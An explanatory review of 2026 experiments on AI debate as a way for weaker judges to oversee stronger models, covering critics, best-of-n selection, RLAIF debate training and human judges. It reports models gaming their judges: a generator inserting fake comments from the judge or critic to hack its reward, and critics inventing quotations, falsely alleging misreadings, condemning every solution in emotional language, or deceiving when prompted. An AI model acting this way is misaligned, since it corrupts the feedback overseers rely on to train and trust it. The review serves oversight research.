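Suppose two debaters have read a story that the judge can't see, and the question is whether the captain survives a storm. The debater arguing that she does can quote the line where she walks ashore, and the opponent has no quotation to counter it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A planner judging a transit design usually has a different problem, because they can read the whole design and still be unable to tell whether the demand forecast is sound.

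The usual form of consultancy also makes debate look better. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. If the consultant is a model that is right 80% of the time and can choose which answer to defend, the same judge will be right 80% of the time. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), human judges in the 2023 consultancies made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. That is a danger with a dishonest model, but these errors are weak evidence about how debate compares with consultancy when the model argues for what it believes.

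### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. No model had to argue for something it thought was false, and the judge saw the whole problem. A model called the generator wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The same model, acting as a critic, then read the solution, decided whether it was right and argued for that view. A weaker model judged the solution. In the comparison, the generator defended its solution and there was no critic.

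The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Plain accuracy can overstate how well a judge performs if it approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41% because its F1 score for recognising wrong solutions is zero.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Solved by generator alone | Solved by judge alone | Judge's gain from debate |
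|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

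Debate helped three of the five judges a lot and did not help the other two. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the critic with a judge that sees only the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than this judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges that heard the critic did about as well as the critic. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the solution-only judge. In the small Qwen pair, it was only 0.7 points better, so the judge had almost nothing to learn from it.

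All three 2018 proposals rely on checking being easier than solving. It was easier for every model here, as models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems scored 76 to 91% as checkers. But that didn't guarantee a useful critic, because the judge could check solutions too, and a critic is useful only if it checks better than the judge.

The two judges that gained nothing from a critic also largely stopped checking solutions themselves when they had one. In a sample of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic and 16 to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The three successful judges kept checking solutions themselves.

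Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, which matters in training because approval would reward the error. The later rebuttals had no measurable effect, and judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from a single independent review, much as it does with critique models that have no opponent. Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs of models and the pairs that gained were also the most capable.

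### Choosing the most damaging critique

The generator and critic in that experiment followed prompts and did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheap way to predict the effects of training. They used best-of-n selection, in which a program generates n texts and keeps the one with the best score. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 52,000 texts at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored every combination. By selecting solutions the judge scored highly and critiques that most lowered those scores, they could vary how strongly each side was optimized to win.

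On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised the judge's approval but lowered the share that were correct. Adding an ordinary, unselected critique reversed this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques brought no further measurable gain on these problems or on puzzles and formal proofs.

Arcadia Alignment calls the result on selecting critiques inconclusive, because the test used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter. The debaters also could not reason privately, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws, realise mid-critique that they weren't flaws, and by then have lost the judge's trust.

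One of the published examples shows another weakness. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the program and the stronger critique were both wrong. The right answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other.

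### Critics that condemn everything

In training, a model can discover a trick on one question and then use it on all the others. Best-of-n selection can't reproduce this because it treats each question separately. Guan and Hou's small models learned little from prover-estimator debate, but two other teams had more success in 2026 with simpler rules.

A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained Qwen3-30B to play both generator and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The generator became more accurate on new problems throughout training. It did better than a generator trained with the same judge and no critic, but worse than one trained with verifiable rewards.

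Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts in four-turn debates agreed with the answer key much less often after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The critic, which was rewarded only for rejections and had the last turn, had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it began by agreeing that a solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

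The generator could still improve because its reward depends on how its solutions compare with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average. However, the published curves come from one run of each set-up. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, all the training methods reached similar accuracy.

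### Training against a weaker judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used more capable models and harder problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human raters. Each round of their debate has four steps:

1. Alice, the generator, reasons in private and then writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
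2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The program asks it eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is frozen, meaning it learns nothing during training. The judge can solve about 66% of the problems by itself, and the model in training soon overtakes it. The researchers had the answers to all the problems but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison where Alice trained on verifiable rewards.

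| How Alice was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and an answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with Bob, her accuracy stayed near its highest level for the rest of training. On a task with no answer key, nobody could see when accuracy peaked and stop training there, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more valuable than one would think from the two-point gain alone.

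To follow the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives it a score of 0.63. If Alice learns to get 25 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the score falls to 0.15, even though 70% of the verdicts are still correct. The judge's score fell steadily when Alice trained without a critic, and it stayed stable for much longer in debate.

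The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, Alice didn't develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the verdicts.

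Bob's usual prompt told him to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It could now hardly solve the problems by itself, and training without a critic went wrong sooner. A critic helped, and a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, helped more. With three turns, Alice nearly matched the accuracy she had reached in two turns with the ordinary judge. The third turn had not helped with the ordinary judge. This is consistent with the tests by Elasky and colleagues, where rebuttals had no effect and the successful judges were good at checking for themselves.

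In two-turn debates with the handicapped judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice had a turn to reply, she used capital letters and made accusations. Kenton and colleagues regard the better verdicts as tentative evidence for longer debates, but say that the players did not behave as they had hoped.

### Players told to mislead

In another test, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to get it wrong. During training she learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions earned more reward, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. She also learned to ignore it when there was no critic, so this effect doesn't depend on debate. Debate again led to a higher peak accuracy and a more robust judge.

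When the prompt told Bob to mislead the handicapped judge, training didn't stop Bob from inventing errors, and the judge still believed Bob. Alice's accuracy improved anyway, much as it did in the MATS experiment. Kenton and colleagues call the test mild because a model that follows a prompt has no settled aim of its own. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

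### Limits on the critic

None of this worked until the researchers limited how much Bob could write. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will normally teach a player to exploit the judge unless something like a word limit prevents it.

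The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. In a separate experiment, Bob received a reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not it favoured Alice. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognise wrong answers himself. The judge may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

The instruction to judge only the final answer makes Bob's task harder still. Alice's answer may be right even if he finds a faulty step, so he or the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure. This removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, where exposing one false step is enough.

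The figures come from four runs with debate, three without a critic and one with verifiable rewards. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training was slower, since only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

### People as judges

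Every judge in these training experiments was a language model. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared models with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

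The study had a between-subjects design. Each person took part in only one of five conditions and saw only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't carry over what they learned from one debate to the next. After exclusions, 507 participants remained. Those in the main condition chose the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

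| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have improved a little even if people had just guessed again. But guessing can't easily explain why 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement changed their minds, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. In consultancy, people switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they became slightly less accurate.

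The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker evidence than the comparison within the debate group. After a debate, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right, compared with 39 of 80 (49%) after a consultancy. With groups of this size, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Among the 45 people in the debate group who began with a false belief about the general subject, the share choosing the true statement rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

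Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate after reading it added no measurable benefit.

### Models judging the same debates

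The study's title overstates its results for models. The table shows how several models did on the same statements when the researchers gave them no initial beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
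| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

One model improved, and the smallest one in the table lost about 25 points. All of these models except Gemma were right much more often after a debate than the people were. The facts were probably in their training data, so the debates gave most of them little new information.

To make room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also ran tests in which the system prompt gave half the judges a false belief about the general subject. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. But the judges' instructions were to keep to an assigned point of view and also to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its assigned view may just have been following the first part of the instructions.

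In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that alone had the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had a wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. The difference was clear only in panels of seven, but it fits the earlier point about voting, that copies of one model don't correct errors they share.

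### Why the results differ

The results depend a good deal on whether the judge lacks facts or skill. In the story experiments, the judge could not know the answer, but a debater could supply it. The people in the October study also lacked facts, since they knew little about the subjects and couldn't look anything up. The models they were compared with mostly knew the facts already. Carro and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason why their model judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues.

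The strength of the judge matters too. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, because a judge of nearly equal ability has little to learn and a very weak one can't evaluate the arguments. The losses of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 4B fit this account, but the results for human judges fit it less well, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Elasky and colleagues propose a more specific test that is easier to apply, though it needs a set of questions with known answers. It measures whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

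Results also vary with the task. A critic can sometimes settle a dispute about a program by giving one input on which the program fails. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, debate did better on programming problems and puzzles than letting the generator use the same amount of extra text to think. On formal proofs, the extra thinking worked better, and a reply from the generator lowered accuracy.

The experimental results conflict most on whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did about as well as one selected for damage. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training without a critic. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-n selection picks from solutions the generator can already write, whereas a generator in training can invent new ways to win that a fixed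 critic won't adapt to. Kenton and colleagues also found that tricks for persuading a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. If that is generally true, tests without training will miss much of the danger and much of what a learning critic can do about it.

### Questions with no answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. Carro and colleagues explain that this makes it difficult to study people's prior beliefs, because people tend to hold strong beliefs about politically divisive subjects, which often have no agreed answer. A debate might change many minds on such a subject without improving anyone's judgment. The one earlier debate experiment they mention that used subjective questions measured how persuasive the models were when they argued for or against their own prior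 views, not whether the judges ended up with better opinions.

Arcadia Alignment begins with checkable tasks because a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Success on checkable tasks is much weaker evidence that a method will work on vaguer ones. Kenton and colleagues expect flattering or merely plausible arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when no calculation can settle the question. Even in mathematics, their judge needed protection from long critiques, and the MATS team's judge was swayed by emotional language.

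Sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues used, could be an intermediate test. Experts who had studied two transit designs for months would check the verdicts that ordinary people reached after an hour of debate. This would work for costs and ridership, where experts can find their own mistakes. But the experts' verdict on how many homes a faster commute is worth would be one more opinion, so a judge who disagreed with it after a good debate would not necessarily be wrong.
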